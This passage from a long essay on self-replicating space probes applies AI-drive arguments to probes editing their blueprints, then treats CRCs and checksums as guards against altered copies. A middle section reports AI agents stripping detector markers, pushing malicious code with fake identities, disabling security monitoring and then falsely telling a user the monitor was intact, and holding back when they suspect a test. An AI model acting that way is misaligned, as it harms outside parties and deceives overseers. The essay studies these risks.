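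Although it is hard to imagine wise human explorers turning all the matter in the galaxy into copies of themselves, we can easily imagine them altering their ships, disagreeing with instructions that are thousands of years old, or deciding that they understand the situation better than the people who sent them. By Wiley's test, we should expect the same of probes.

The builders could avoid this by making the controlling program simple. A probe that can only follow its instructions won't redesign itself, but it also can't inspect its offspring intelligently, and it will cope badly with planets its builders didn't foresee. Such a probe is close to the crude replicator in Wiley's list. A more intelligent probe is better protected against accidents, but it could also change the blueprint on purpose.

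### Would a probe want faithful copies?

There is a well-known reason to think that an intelligent probe would refuse to make the most important changes to its offspring. Omohundro (2008) argues in *The Basic AI Drives* that advanced AI systems of any design will share certain tendencies, including protecting their goals, unless their designers explicitly counteract them. He expects almost all systems to guard their utility functions against modification. A *utility function* is a rule that scores each possible outcome, so that the system can prefer outcomes with higher scores.

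Suppose a probe's only goal is to map planets, and write *U* for the number of planets that it and its descendants map. The probe is deciding whether to give its offspring the same goal or a different one, *V*, such as collecting metal. It judges both options by the goal it has now. Offspring that pursue *U* will choose whatever they expect to produce the most maps, while equally capable offspring that pursue *V* will map planets only when that helps them to collect metal. So the expected value of *U* can't be higher with the new goal:

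E[*U* | offspring pursue *V*] ≤ E[*U* | offspring pursue *U*]

The probe therefore has a reason to copy its goal exactly and to check the copy. On this view, the controlling mind shares the engineer's aim, and would want a strong check on its offspring's goals even if the builders had forgotten to include one.

However, the argument covers only the goal, which is a small part of the blueprint. The same paper predicts that goal-seeking systems will want to improve themselves. A probe that cares about maps has good reason to give its offspring a better telescope, a faster engine and a better planning program, since each could increase *U*. In von Neumann's notation, it would change F into F′ as long as the goal survived. If the builders want exact copies, a probe with settled goals may be one of the most persistent sources of deliberate changes. The argument is more reassuring if they only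 want the mission to stay the same, but it can still fail.

The probe's goals may never have been what the builders intended. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that people currently know less about predicting and controlling advanced AI than about predicting and controlling other people. A probe with the wrong goal will protect it just as carefully as it would the right one, and will see the builders' restrictions as obstacles. A mind that wants more probes, for instance, would gain by removing the limit on offspring. Omohundro adds that some exceptional systems will want to modify their utility functions, so a probe's mind could also lack the tendency to protect its goals.

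A probe with the right goal can also make a harmful change that it believes is an improvement. Suppose one probe loses several offspring in a dusty region and raises the offspring limit from two to three to compensate. Its descendants inherit the new limit and carry it into regions with no dust. After 20 generations of steady growth, the newest generation of that line is about 3,300 times as large as it would have been with the old limit. The decision was sensible where the probe made it, but the harm grows even if no later probe makes a mistake. Testing would catch some of these errors. But Finnveden and colleagues note that testers can't feasibly reproduce every situation, especially ones that unfold over long periods, and this limits how well they could test a redesign meant to work for 20,000 generations.

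Local conditions can also favour changing the blueprint. Suppose it requires copper wiring, and a probe arrives somewhere with plenty of aluminium but hardly any accessible copper. A probe that will only make faithful copies cannot reproduce there, so the next systems along will receive only descendants of a probe that redesigned the wiring. If willingness to edit the blueprint is heritable, selection favours it, even when every edit is harmless and most probes would refuse to make one. Builders could reduce this pressure by including approved alternatives for scarce materials, but they would have to guess which shortages the probes will meet.

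A probe can fail in these ways without turning against its builders. In the last two cases, it has exactly the goal they gave it and edits the blueprint to do the job well.

### What AI systems have already done

Until recently, nobody knew whether a capable machine would alter its own design or weaken a check to complete its work. AI systems from 2025 and 2026 provide some evidence, though they are very different from probes.

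AI systems can redesign parts of themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI presented in 2025, is a programming agent that rewrites its own code, tests the new versions and builds on the ones that work. It could change only the software around its language model, not the model itself. Its score on a standard set of programming problems rose from 20% to 50%. The researchers had asked it to improve itself, so the result shows ability more than willingness. In one experiment, they wanted the agent to stop making false reports about its work, but one version removed the markers that their detector relied on, leaving the detector with nothing to find.

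A more serious case occurred in July 2026, during hacking tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a security exercise with seven models. In ten runs, an AI agent acted against real people or organizations outside the exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those ten were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

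Mythos 5 was trying to do what a builder could do to a blueprint before launch. If the maintainer had accepted its code, the code would have become part of the official version, and copies containing it would have matched any check value computed from that version. It failed because a person read the proposed change. One agent in the tests also left instructions and online accounts that later agents found and used. A check on a probe's blueprint would miss anything passed between generations this way, because it isn't in the file.

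Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. UK AISI attributes their behaviour mainly to persistence at a hard task. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe the task had no permitted solution, but agents also overstepped in runs where they had what they needed.

AISI researchers then replayed the worst case in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often went ahead with the attack in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that the attack would harm real people. It often justified this by claiming, on poor evidence, that its target was simulated. It continued in three of 25 trials even when a note in its working summary explicitly told it not to attack. Six of the seven models they tested frequently showed the same gap between answers and actions. So if designers question a probe's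 mind before trusting it with replication, a reassuring answer may not predict what the mind does in the middle of a long task.

OpenAI's two incidents from October 2026 are closer to the problem of a probe and its check. In one, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), an agent making a repair turned off automatic alerts to the company's security team. It had treated an earlier instruction not to send messages during a search as a reason to turn the alerts off. In the other, an agent moving a program to a new setting left out the program's connection to the monitoring system so that the result would match a reference version. It then told the user that it hadn't removed the monitor. A probe that did the same would build an offspring without its check and report that the check was there.

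OpenAI has suggested that this could be "benign" over-persistence but doesn't yet have a satisfying explanation. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that both incidents happened during internal coding tasks and that the company didn't rank them among its most severe.

Together these cases show that capable systems will sometimes exceed their instructions or weaken a safeguard when that helps them finish a task, even without a hostile builder or a wish to escape. It is much harder to say how often a probe would do this. UK AISI deliberately gave the models internet access and switched off some of their safety filters in its tests, and it warns that a small number of events under such specific conditions can't show how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. None of the models in these incidents changed its own underlying network or built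 a successor. A civilization able to launch self-replicating probes might also have solved problems of AI control that we haven't.

For a line of 20,000 generations to have a 99% chance of crossing the galaxy without an unauthorized redesign, the chance of one in each generation must be no more than about one in two million. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about six million trials without a failure. The probe's mind would also have to behave in the trials as it would on the mission, but Järviniemi and colleagues found that AI models generally don't attack when they suspect their alignment is being tested. Builders who can't run such trials should assume, when choosing a check, that some probe in the line will try to get a changed blueprint past it.

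## Choosing a checksum or cyclic redundancy check for accidental errors

Almost every copy of a large blueprint will contain accidental errors. Suppose the complete design of a probe and its factory takes up a terabit, or 10¹² bits. At one wrong bit in 10⁹, the rate that Ellery and Eiben call routine for space systems, each copy would contain about 1,000 wrong bits. Error correction should remove most of them, but the parent probe still needs a reliable way to detect any that remain. Checksums and CRCs are the usual tools, but they miss different errors, and the differences matter more as the file gets longer.

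### What simple sums miss

A single parity bit misses every error that flips two bits. One improvement is to write the blueprint in rows of 32 bits and keep one parity bit for each column. Two flips then cancel only if they fall in the same column, which happens about 3% of the time.

Adding the rows as ordinary numbers roughly halves that figure. Two flips in the same column leave the sum unchanged only if one turns a 0 into a 1 and the other turns a 1 into a 0, which happens about half the time. Koopman and colleagues simulated 32-bit sums on 1,024-bit messages and found that the sums missed 1.5% to 1.6% of two-bit errors, depending on what happens to the digit carried out of the leftmost column. Sums do worst when half the bits in the data are ones, and a well-compressed blueprint would have roughly that proportion.

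A sum also doesn't depend on the order of the numbers. If part of the blueprint contains the numbers 5, 9 and 2, a copying fault that swaps the first two doesn't change the total. The *Fletcher checksum*, published in 1982, fixes this by adding up the running totals of the first sum to make a second one. For 5, 9 and 2, the running totals are 5, 14 and 16, which add up to 35. After the swap, they are 9, 14 and 16, which add up to 39.

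| Numbers in the copy | Plain sum | Sum of the running totals |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 9, 2 (correct) | 16 | 35 |
| 9, 5, 2 | 16 | 39 |
| 6, 7, 3 | 16 | 35 |

The second sum catches the swap because it effectively multiplies each number by its distance from the end. It misses the error in the last row, where changes of +1, −2 and +1 cancel in both sums. In the 32-bit version, which adds 16-bit numbers, it also misses a swap of two numbers 65,535 places apart, because their multipliers wrap round to the same value.

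A 32-bit Fletcher checksum catches every two-bit error in files of up to about a million bits. *Large-Block Modular Addition Checksum Algorithms* (2023) shows that adding the data in larger blocks can, for practical purposes, extend this to files several times as long. That is still far short of a terabit, and CRCs are better at shorter lengths too. Koopman and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a well-chosen 12-bit CRC outperforms a 16-bit Fletcher checksum.

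Checksums are attractive mainly because they are simple and fast. *Fast CRCs (Extended Version)* (2010) calculates that a simple column-parity check is four times as fast as its fast CRC. That difference might matter in a busy network, but a few extra minutes would make little difference to a probe that spends years mining metal and building a factory.

### A cyclic redundancy check worked by hand

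A CRC is the remainder from a long division that is easier than the ordinary kind, because there is no carrying or borrowing. To subtract one row of bits from another, write 0 where the two bits are the same and 1 where they differ. (Mathematicians treat the rows as polynomials, so that 1011 stands for *x*³ + *x* + 1, but the bits are enough to do the calculation.)

To divide the message 1101 by 1011, we first add three zeros to the message, giving 1101000, to make room for the three-bit remainder that a four-bit divisor leaves. We then line up the divisor under the leftmost 1, subtract, and repeat until the result is shorter than the divisor.

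| Step | Start with | Subtract | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1101000 | 1011000 | 0110000 |
| 2 | 0110000 | 0101100 | 0011100 |
| 3 | 0011100 | 0010110 | 0001010 |
| 4 | 0001010 | 0001011 | 0000001 |

The remainder is 001. Replacing the three zeros with this remainder gives 1101001, which is exactly divisible by 1011. To check a copy, the parent divides it by 1011, and any remainder other than 000 means the copy has changed.

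Now suppose that damage turns 1101001 into 1100010. Three bits are wrong, but the division still leaves 000, so the damaged copy passes. Subtracting one from the other shows why:

1101001 − 1100010 = 0001011

The difference is the divisor itself, and the sum of two multiples of the divisor is also a multiple. In general, damage can be written as a row of bits with a 1 wherever a bit flipped. The check misses the damage if that row is a multiple of the divisor and detects it otherwise.

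Whether a CRC misses an error doesn't depend on the contents of the blueprint, so an engineer can find out exactly which errors it misses by studying the divisor. For the same reason, Koopman and colleagues could calculate their CRC results exactly, whereas they had to estimate most of their checksum results by simulating random messages.

### What a CRC guarantees

Engineers call damage to a short stretch of the file a *burst* and measure its length from the first wrong bit to the last, including any correct bits in between. A CRC with an *r*-bit check value catches every burst of up to *r* bits, as long as its divisor begins and ends with a 1.

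An *r*-bit CRC misses an error only if the error pattern is a multiple of the divisor, which has *r* + 1 bits. Every such multiple is at least as long as the divisor, because its first 1 comes from the first 1s of the two numbers multiplied and its last 1 comes from their last 1s. The CRC therefore detects every burst of *r* bits or fewer. For a 32-bit CRC, the shortest burst that can escape detection is 33 bits long, and of the two billion or so possible patterns of that length, only the divisor does.

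This guarantee depends on the order of the bits. Firewire, a standard for connecting computer equipment, sends the bits of each byte in the opposite order from the one its CRC uses. Koopman and colleagues report that this cuts the longest error burst the CRC is guaranteed to detect from 32 bits to 25. A probe's designers could make the same mistake when laying out the blueprint in memory.

For scattered damage, the guarantee depends on the code's *Hamming distance*, the smallest number of flipped bits that can turn one valid message and its check value into another valid pair. A code with distance 6 catches every error of one to five flips. For a CRC, the distance is the smallest number of 1s in any nonzero multiple of the divisor that fits into the file.

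In the worked example, every nonzero multiple of 1011 that fits into seven bits has at least three 1s, so the distance is 3 and the CRC catches any one or two bit flips. If the message is one bit longer, the total length is eight bits, and 10000001, which is also a multiple of 1011, fits. Two flips seven places apart then go undetected, and the distance drops to 2.

The same thing happens to every CRC, because a longer file has room for all the old multiples and some new ones. The distance can therefore stay the same or fall as the file grows, but it can't rise. Koopman and colleagues list the longest message, in bits, for which various divisors keep each distance. Three of their 32-bit divisors, written in the usual base-16 shorthand, show how much the choice matters:

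| Divisor | Distance 6 up to | Distance 5 up to | Distance 4 up to | Distance 3 up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0x82608EDB (CRC-32) | 268 | 2,974 | 91,607 | 4.29 billion |
| 0x8F6E37A0 | 5,243 | – | 2.15 billion | – |
| 0x90022004 | 32,738 | – | 65,506 | – |

At lengths beyond the last figure in each row, the distance is 2. The two lower divisors contain an even number of 1s, and so do all their multiples. An error goes undetected only if its pattern of flips is a multiple of the divisor, so these two divisors catch every odd number of flips, and their distance is never 5 or 3.

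For a terabit file, all three divisors have a Hamming distance of only 2, so each misses some two-bit errors. CRC-32 misses two flipped bits when they are a multiple of 4,294,967,295 places apart, and a terabit file contains over 100 trillion such pairs. These are only about one in 4.3 billion of all possible pairs, so CRC-32 is still far better than a sum that misses one pair in 65, but it no longer guarantees detection of every error of two, three, four or five flips.

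A CRC keeps its short-range guarantee for flips that are close together, however long the file is. Koopman and colleagues give the example of a particle that strikes a memory chip at the corner where four cells meet and flips all four. If the chip has 256 bits per row and stores them in order, the four flips are within 258 bits of each other in the file. CRC-32 has distance 6 over that span, so it will catch them if the file has no other errors. In a terabit file, the CRC no longer guarantees detection of flips that are far apart, and 1,000 random flips will nearly all be far apart.

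### Checking each block and then the whole file

The remedy is to keep the checked pieces short. The builders could divide the terabit into blocks of 32,000 bits (4,000 bytes) and give each its own 32-bit check value, using the divisor 0x90022004. The check values for the roughly 31 million blocks would add only 0.1% to the size of the blueprint. Each block has distance 6, so bit flips can go undetected only if every damaged block contains at least six of them. The whole terabit therefore also has a distance of at least 6.

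If a copy has 1,000 random flips, almost all of them will be in separate blocks, so about 1,000 blocks will fail their checks. Six flips would land in the same block in only about one copy in 2 × 10²², and even then the check would usually detect them. The parent can also recopy only the bad blocks. With a single check on the whole file, it would have to recopy the whole file whenever the check failed.

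The designers of CAN XL, a network standard for vehicles, faced a similar choice. Senger (2020) proposes CRCs for its headers and frames that keep a Hamming distance of 6 at every message length the standard allows. In both cases, the engineer first limits the message length and then picks a divisor that works well up to that limit.

Block checks can miss blocks that are intact but misplaced or out of date. If a copying fault swaps two blocks along with their check values, both still pass. So does a block that the parent has copied twice, or an old block left in memory by a failed write. Including each block's position number in the data covered by its check would catch swapped and duplicated blocks. A second check on the whole file would catch all three faults and give another chance of catching a badly garbled block, which gets past a 32-bit CRC about once in 4.3 billion times.

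This outer check should be wider than 32 bits, because it has to cover the whole terabit. With a 64-bit CRC, the builders can choose a divisor with an even number of 1s, which catches every odd number of flips, and with no two-flip escape until the flips are about 9 × 10¹⁸ places apart. It then has distance 4 over a terabit, and it misses heavy damage only about once in 10¹⁹ times. *Fast CRCs* describes a 64-bit CRC that needs about 1.5 operations per byte, so a processor doing a billion operations a second could check the terabit in just over three minutes. Koopman and colleagues warned in 2015 that there was little research on checks of this width, so the builders would need to analyse their divisor carefully. (A cryptographic hash could also serve as the outer check, and would be much harder to forge.)

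A small check nested inside a larger one can increase the distance, but Koopman and colleagues found no evidence that putting several checks on the same data does. Their example of nesting is ARINC-629, an aircraft network that adds a parity bit to every 16-bit word and a 16-bit sum to the whole message. Either check alone can miss two flipped bits. The combination has distance 4 because an error that escapes both checks must flip two bits in one word, to preserve its parity, and two more in another word, to restore the sum.

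Some small design mistakes can undo these guarantees. If each block begins with a field giving its length, one flipped bit in that field can make the parent look for the check value in the wrong place, where it may find bits that happen to match. Fixed-length blocks avoid this. A CRC that starts its calculation from zero can't detect extra zeros at the front of the data, but starting from any other value solves the problem.

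Bit flips also accumulate in storage. A block that picks up one flip every few decades could have six by the time the probe arrives. The probe should therefore check its blocks regularly during the journey and replace any bad block from another copy, before the block has so many flips that the check could fail to detect them.

### What errors look like in practice

A distance of 6 is most useful when errors are a few random flips. Stone and Partridge, in *When the CRC and TCP Checksum Disagree* (2000), tested whether errors on the internet were like that. Internet data travels in packets that usually carry two checks. Each link along the route adds a CRC and tests it at the other end. The original sender adds a 16-bit sum, the TCP checksum, which only the final receiver tests. Since the link CRCs should catch all but one in 4 billion errors, the TCP checksum should detect almost none.

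Stone and Partridge recorded traffic over two years and collected the packets that failed the TCP checksum. The conference abstract describes 100,000 of these packets and a failure rate of about one packet in 30,000. The full paper describes a larger collection and gives rates from one in 1,100 to one in 32,000. They compared damaged packets with the good copies the senders transmitted afterwards and identified nearly 100 error patterns, which accounted for about half of the failures.

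Many of these errors did not resemble random bit flips. *Really End-to-end or CRC vs everything else?*, a later mailing-list discussion of the same data, lists mixed-up buffers (temporary stores of data), transposed data, buffers cut short, missing bytes or words, and wrong bits. Stone reanalysed the damage as bursts for that discussion and wrote that the results clearly contradicted the traditional assumption about errors on links.

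The link CRCs missed this damage because much of it happened inside the machines, which link CRCs do not cover. Stone (2001), in *What should e2e protocols know about lower layers?*, quotes Partridge's recollection that some computers damaged about one packet in 100. Their faulty network adapters changed the data after the computer had calculated the TCP checksum but before the adapter calculated the CRC, so the CRC matched the damaged data.

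*How both TCP and Ethernet checksums fail* (2015) describes a failure at Twitter in which a faulty switch damaged packets. Switches calculate a new CRC for each packet they pass on, so a packet damaged inside the switch could leave with a valid CRC. Engineers later found that a bug in the operating system had also contributed. The errors continued after they replaced the switch, because bad data was still in a cache, and stopped only when someone cleared the cache.

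A line of probes could fail in the same way if every probe calculates new check values for the copy it passes on. Any damage in its own memory would then get valid check values, and all its descendants would accept it. Each parent should therefore pass on the original builders' check values unchanged with the blocks, and test the finished copy against them as late as possible before building from it.

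CRCs are less effective against this kind of damage, but their performance is still predictable. In *Cyclic Redundancy Checks and Error Detection*, Jepsen (2022) generated 727,552 damaged packets, with errors modelled on the ones in these earlier studies, and tested 26 different 16-bit CRCs on them. A 16-bit check that misses one error in 65,536 should miss about 11 of these packets, and the CRCs missed 11.1 on average. The smallest error that escaped had 188 wrong bits, far more than any Hamming distance guarantees a CRC will detect. Against heavy damage, the width of the check value matters much more than the divisor.

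The divisor still made some difference. The popular CRC-16 missed 28 packets, more than any other in the test. Koopman and colleagues list choosing a CRC for its popularity as the first of their "deadly sins".

### Newer evidence and the case for replacing CRC-32

Errors still get through in transfers of very large files. *Huge Data is outgrowing the Internet's file transfer protocols* (Partridge, 2020) describes a 2018 study of such scientific files by Liu and colleagues. In about one transfer in 121, the transfer program reported success, but a digest of the whole file didn't match the original's. The files contain so many packets that the error rate per bit could still be very low. A terabit blueprint is large enough to have the same problem.

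Shannigrahi, Partridge and Betten (2021) note in *Measuring and understanding errors in the Internet* that there is no comprehensive census of errors on the current internet, and that new equipment has brought new sources of them. Sahu (2019) notes that some of the faults behind the 2000 results have become less common, and that privacy concerns would make it hard to repeat the study. Probe builders will have even less data, since nobody has measured how often each kind of error occurs in a machine that copies its own blueprint after centuries in space.

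CRC-32 dates from a period when engineers expected different errors. *How better protocols could solve those problems better* (Partridge, 2020) traces CRC-32's popularity to a 1975 study by Joseph Hammond, J. E. Brown and S. S. Liu at Georgia Tech, which modelled transmission errors. Partridge would prefer a check tuned to the errors that networks actually produce. A cryptographic hash can't be tuned this way, because it has the same chance of missing any change, including a single flipped bit.

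In *error detection*, a discussion on the same mailing list, one engineer argues the opposite, calling it a mistake to prefer error-detecting codes to cryptographic hashes. The engineer reasons that modern processors can calculate a hash quickly, and that a check only has to miss errors less often than the next most likely fault occurs. By the engineer's figures, disks return wrong data without warning about once in 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ reads, while a 128-bit hash misses about one error in 3 × 10³⁸.

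Much of this disagreement depends on the width of the check. A 32-bit CRC that never misses a small error is clearly better at catching small errors than a 32-bit hash that misses one in 4.3 billion. But a 128-bit hash is so unlikely to miss an error that the CRC's guarantee has almost no practical value. Storing a 128-bit hash for each of the probe's 31 million blocks would add only 0.4% to the blueprint. The CRC is still attractive for blocks because its circuit has fewer parts that could fail over a long journey, and because engineers can prove which errors it catches.

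Where the check happens matters as much as its type. *Design and Modeling of a New File Transfer Architecture*, by Jain, Sarabi and colleagues, lists memory access and hardware faults alongside network transmission as sources of error, and proposes a new way of transferring files to reduce undetected errors. A check on the finished file would have caught the damage inside Twitter's switch, but replacing CRC-32 on each link with a better CRC would not have.

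### Encrypting the blueprint so that errors scramble it

A different approach is to make any damaged blueprint unreadable. Under the Foresight Guidelines, a set of safety rules for nanotechnology, any machine that carries instructions for building itself should encrypt them "such that any replication error will randomize its blueprint" (as reproduced by Freitas and Merkle). A copy with an error would then carry a random blueprint, which is very unlikely to describe a working machine.

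The rules began with a workshop in 1999. A later version, *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006), gives the example of a machine that stores no instructions and receives them by encrypted broadcast. That could work in a factory on Earth, but a probe would have to rely on a transmitter many light-years away for as long as it reproduced. The probe needs a blueprint on board, so the original rule is the relevant one.

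Ordinary encryption doesn't have the effect that the rule asks for. A typical cipher, such as AES, uses a secret key to scramble 128 bits at a time, and a terabit contains about 7.8 billion of these cipher blocks. How far an error spreads depends on the *mode*, the method of applying the cipher to a long file:

| Mode | Effect of one flipped bit in the encrypted copy |
|---|---|
| Each cipher block separately (ECB) | Garbles one cipher block |
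| Cipher block chaining (CBC) | Garbles one cipher block and flips one bit in the next |
| Counter mode (CTR) | Flips one bit |

In CBC, the computer decrypts each block and combines the result with the previous encrypted block, so an error in one encrypted block affects only that block and the next. In counter mode, the cipher produces a stream of random-looking bits, and the computer flips the blueprint's bits wherever the stream has a 1. A bit flipped in the encrypted copy is therefore also flipped in the decrypted one. For example, one flipped bit from copying damage could raise a probe's offspring limit from 2 to 130 in the decrypted blueprint.

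A single flipped bit in the blueprint, the most basic copying error, leaves nearly all of it intact. Some other errors ruin most of the file. A wrong bit in the key garbles everything, and a lost bit shifts everything after it out of position.

An *all-or-nothing transform*, which the cryptographer Ronald Rivest introduced in 1997, comes much closer to the rule. It makes every part of the file depend on every other part. In Rivest's version, the computer picks a random key *K* and encrypts the blueprint with it, much as in counter mode. It then computes a scrambled value *h* from each encrypted block and its position, and stores one extra block at the end:

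final block = *K* ⊕ *h*₁ ⊕ *h*₂ ⊕ … ⊕ *h*ₙ

The symbol ⊕ stands for the carry-free subtraction used in the CRC example. To read the blueprint, the probe recomputes all the *h* values and subtracts them from the final block, which leaves *K*. If a single bit has changed, its block's *h* is completely different, the probe gets the wrong key, and the whole blueprint decrypts to noise. With 128-bit values, the chance that several errors cancel and give the right key is about one in 3 × 10³⁸.

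Encrypting the blueprint, like using the check value as the key to the construction instructions, leaves no yes-or-no step for a fault to bypass. But the parent must still recognize when decryption has produced noise, because a factory that followed random instructions might damage itself before it stopped. Koopman and colleagues point out that encryption protects data from errors only if there is a reliable way to validate the decrypted result. The builders should therefore put a known pattern or a check value inside the blueprint, and have the parent test it after decrypting and before building anything.

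The transform also makes ordinary damage much more serious. At 1,000 wrong bits per copy, every copy would be unreadable, so the parent has to correct the encrypted file and check every block before decrypting it. The block checks should also cover the encrypted data because, if the builders encrypt a CRC along with its block, one flipped bit can become dozens after decryption, and the CRC's distance no longer guarantees that it will detect the error. To read only one part of the design, such as the instructions for repairing a pump, a probe also has to process the entire terabit.

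A parent should copy its encrypted blueprint without decrypting it, just as von Neumann's machine B copies a description without interpreting it. If the parent decrypts the blueprint, a memory error occurs, and the parent then encrypts the result for its offspring, the transform will protect the damaged version as well as it would have protected the original. Rivest's transform uses no secret, so any probe that can read its blueprint can also change it and apply the transform again.

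## Calculating how many corrupted blueprints pass each check

Probes that explore the whole galaxy copy their blueprint so many times that a corrupted copy might pass even a very good check. An engineer can estimate how many corrupted copies will pass and give the check enough bits to keep that number as low as the mission needs.

### The escape formula

Let *N* be the number of copies the probes make, *p* the chance that a copy contains an error when the parent checks it, and *q* the chance that the check passes a copy with an error. On average *N* × *p* copies are bad, and a fraction *q* of those get through:

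expected escapes = *N* × *p* × *q*

(The earlier comparison with cancer called the last two *c* and *m*, and used *p* for the chance of a runaway line.)

For *N*, take Wiley's 10¹¹ replications. The size of the blueprint is a guess, since nobody has designed such a probe. Freitas and Merkle put the genetic description of a human body at just under 10¹⁰ bits, and cite estimates of the brain's storage that run from 10⁹ to 10¹⁸ bits. A terabit, or 10¹² bits, is about 100 human genomes, which leaves some room for a mind. Suppose also that error correction has brought the bit error rate down to 10⁻¹⁵, the rate that Ellery and Eiben call desirable. The chance that at least one of the *n* = 10¹² bits is still wrong is

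*p* = 1 − (1 − 10⁻¹⁵)ⁿ ≈ 0.001

so about 100 million of the 10¹¹ copies are bad.

*q* depends on the kind of damage. The easiest case to calculate is damage so thorough that the copy might as well be random bits. An *r*-bit check value has 2^*r* possible values, only one of which matches, so *q* is about 2^−*r*. *Internet Protocol Small Computer System Interface (iSCSI) Cyclic Redundancy Check (CRC)/Checksum Considerations* (Sheinwald, Satran and colleagues, 2002) gives the exact figure for a CRC as 2^−*r* − 2^−*n*, where *n* is the combined length of the data and check value. The subtracted term is the chance that the random bits happen to be the correct blueprint, and it is negligible here. Koopman and colleagues note that for damage like this, only the width of the check matters and its type is largely irrelevant.

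| Width of check | *q* | Expected escapes among 10¹¹ copies |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 1 in 65,536 | about 1,500 |
| 32 bits | 1 in 4.3 billion | 0.023 |
| 64 bits | 1 in 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 5 × 10⁻¹² |
| 256 bits | 1 in 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ | 9 × 10⁻⁷⁰ |

When the expected number of corrupted blueprints that pass the check is far below one, it nearly equals the probability that at least one passes. With a 32-bit check, about one galaxy in 43 would have a corrupted blueprint that passes.

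Aviation engineers make the same calculation. In an example from Koopman and colleagues, an autopilot's control panel sends 72,000 messages an hour, each with a chance of about 5 in a million of containing an error. An ideal 16-bit check would miss about 6 × 10⁻⁶ errors an hour, which exceeds the limit of 10⁻⁹ for a failure that could cause a collision. A 32-bit check would miss about 9 × 10⁻¹¹.

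### How wide the check has to be

If the engineer will accept *e* expected escapes, then *N* × *p* × 2^−*r* must be no more than *e*, which gives

*r* ≥ log₂(*Np* / *e*)

With 100 million bad copies, a check needs 27 bits to bring the expected number that pass below one, 47 bits to bring it below one millionth, and 57 bits to bring it below one billionth. A thousand times as many copies would require only ten more bits. For Sagan and Newman's 10⁴⁷ probes, a check would need only 147 bits to keep the expected number below one.

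Designers have to choose a value for *e*, because the mathematics doesn't determine one. Sheinwald and colleagues were choosing a check for a protocol that connects computers to storage over a network. They wanted missed errors to be "next-to-impossible" and admit that they took their targets from physics. Their upper limit was 10⁻²³, based on Avogadro's number, and they hoped for 10⁻⁴⁵.

The engineer may also care more about the number of altered probes than the number of escapes. An altered blueprint that passes has the same check value as the original, so it will pass again whenever a descendant copies it. The average number of probes an escape affects therefore depends on how many descendants the average probe has. Each pair of a probe and one of its ancestors adds one to the total count of ancestors and one to the total count of descendants, so the average probe has as many descendants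 as ancestors, which is at most about 20,000 in Tipler's faster scenario. The 0.023 escapes from a 32-bit check therefore mean up to about 470 altered probes on average. Most galaxies would have none, but a few where the escape came early would have an enormous number. If *e* limits altered probes instead of escapes, the check needs up to 15 more bits.

### Most bad copies have one wrong bit

Treating the damage as random bits was convenient, but it doesn't fit this case. At an average of 0.001 wrong bits per copy, a bad copy is almost always a perfect blueprint with one bit flipped. If the flips are independent, the numbers are:

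| Wrong bits in the copy | Expected copies among 10¹¹ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9 million |
| 2 | 50,000 |
| 3 | 17 |
| 4 | 0.004 |

A CRC catches every single flip, so only the 50,000 or so copies with two or more wrong bits can escape. About 1.16 × 10¹⁴ of the 5 × 10²³ pairs of bits in a terabit file have a spacing that CRC-32 misses, so the expected number of escapes is

50,000 × (1.16 × 10¹⁴) / (5 × 10²³) ≈ 0.000012

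The 17 copies with three wrong bits add almost nothing to this. The result is about 2,000 times lower than the 0.023 in the first table. The whole improvement comes from the single flips, because CRC-32 misses two-flip errors about as often as it misses random bits.

Sheinwald and colleagues give the general formula. If *A*ᵢ is the number of patterns of *i* flips that the CRC misses, *ε* is the bit error rate and *d* is the Hamming distance, the chance that a copy is bad and also passes is

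*p* × *q* = Σ *A*ᵢ *ε*ⁱ (1 − *ε*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *d* to *n*

Here *d* is 2, and the first term is 1.16 × 10¹⁴ × 10⁻³⁰. Multiplying by 10¹¹ copies gives 0.000012 again. Because the first term contains *ε*², doubling the error rate quadruples the number of corrupted copies that pass, whereas that number would only double if *q* were fixed. At an error rate of 10⁻¹², or an average of one wrong bit per copy, about six corrupted copies would pass CRC-32.

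Other 32-bit checks perform very differently on the same copies:

| 32-bit check | Expected escapes |
|---|---|
| Plain sum | about 800 |
| Fletcher checksum | 0.024 |
| Ideal hash | 0.023 |
| CRC-32 | 0.000012 |

The plain sum does so badly because it misses about 1.6% of two-flip errors. The Fletcher checksum misses about one in two million. It misses two flips only if they are in the same position within their 16-bit numbers, go in opposite directions, and are a multiple of 65,535 numbers apart.

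So 2^−*r* isn't an upper limit on *q*. Sheinwald and colleagues report Wolf's finding that some CRC codes miss more errors at other bit error rates than at 50%, which makes the data completely random. Engineers once assumed that 50% was the worst case.

The 64-bit CRC suggested earlier for the whole file makes escapes even rarer. It has distance 4 over a terabit, so a copy must have at least four wrong bits to escape. (*Fast CRCs* (2010) gives the length limit for the usual *r*-bit design as 2^(*r*−1) − 1 bits.) The expected number of copies with four or more wrong bits is only 0.004 in the whole galaxy, and the check misses about one in 9 × 10¹⁸ of them, so the expected number of escapes is 5 × 10⁻²².

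With the 32,000-bit blocks recommended earlier, corruption would escape detection only if six bits flipped in one block, and the expected number of copies with that much damage is 5 × 10⁻⁴⁸. Some fault that the calculation leaves out will be much more likely than that, so the figure is not a realistic forecast.

Koopman and colleagues get a similar result for the autopilot. A well-chosen 10-bit CRC catches every error of one or two bit flips in those messages, and three flips occur less than once in 500 billion hours. The CRC is therefore safer than an ideal 32-bit hash, even if it misses every three-flip error.

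### Why a hash can miss a single flip

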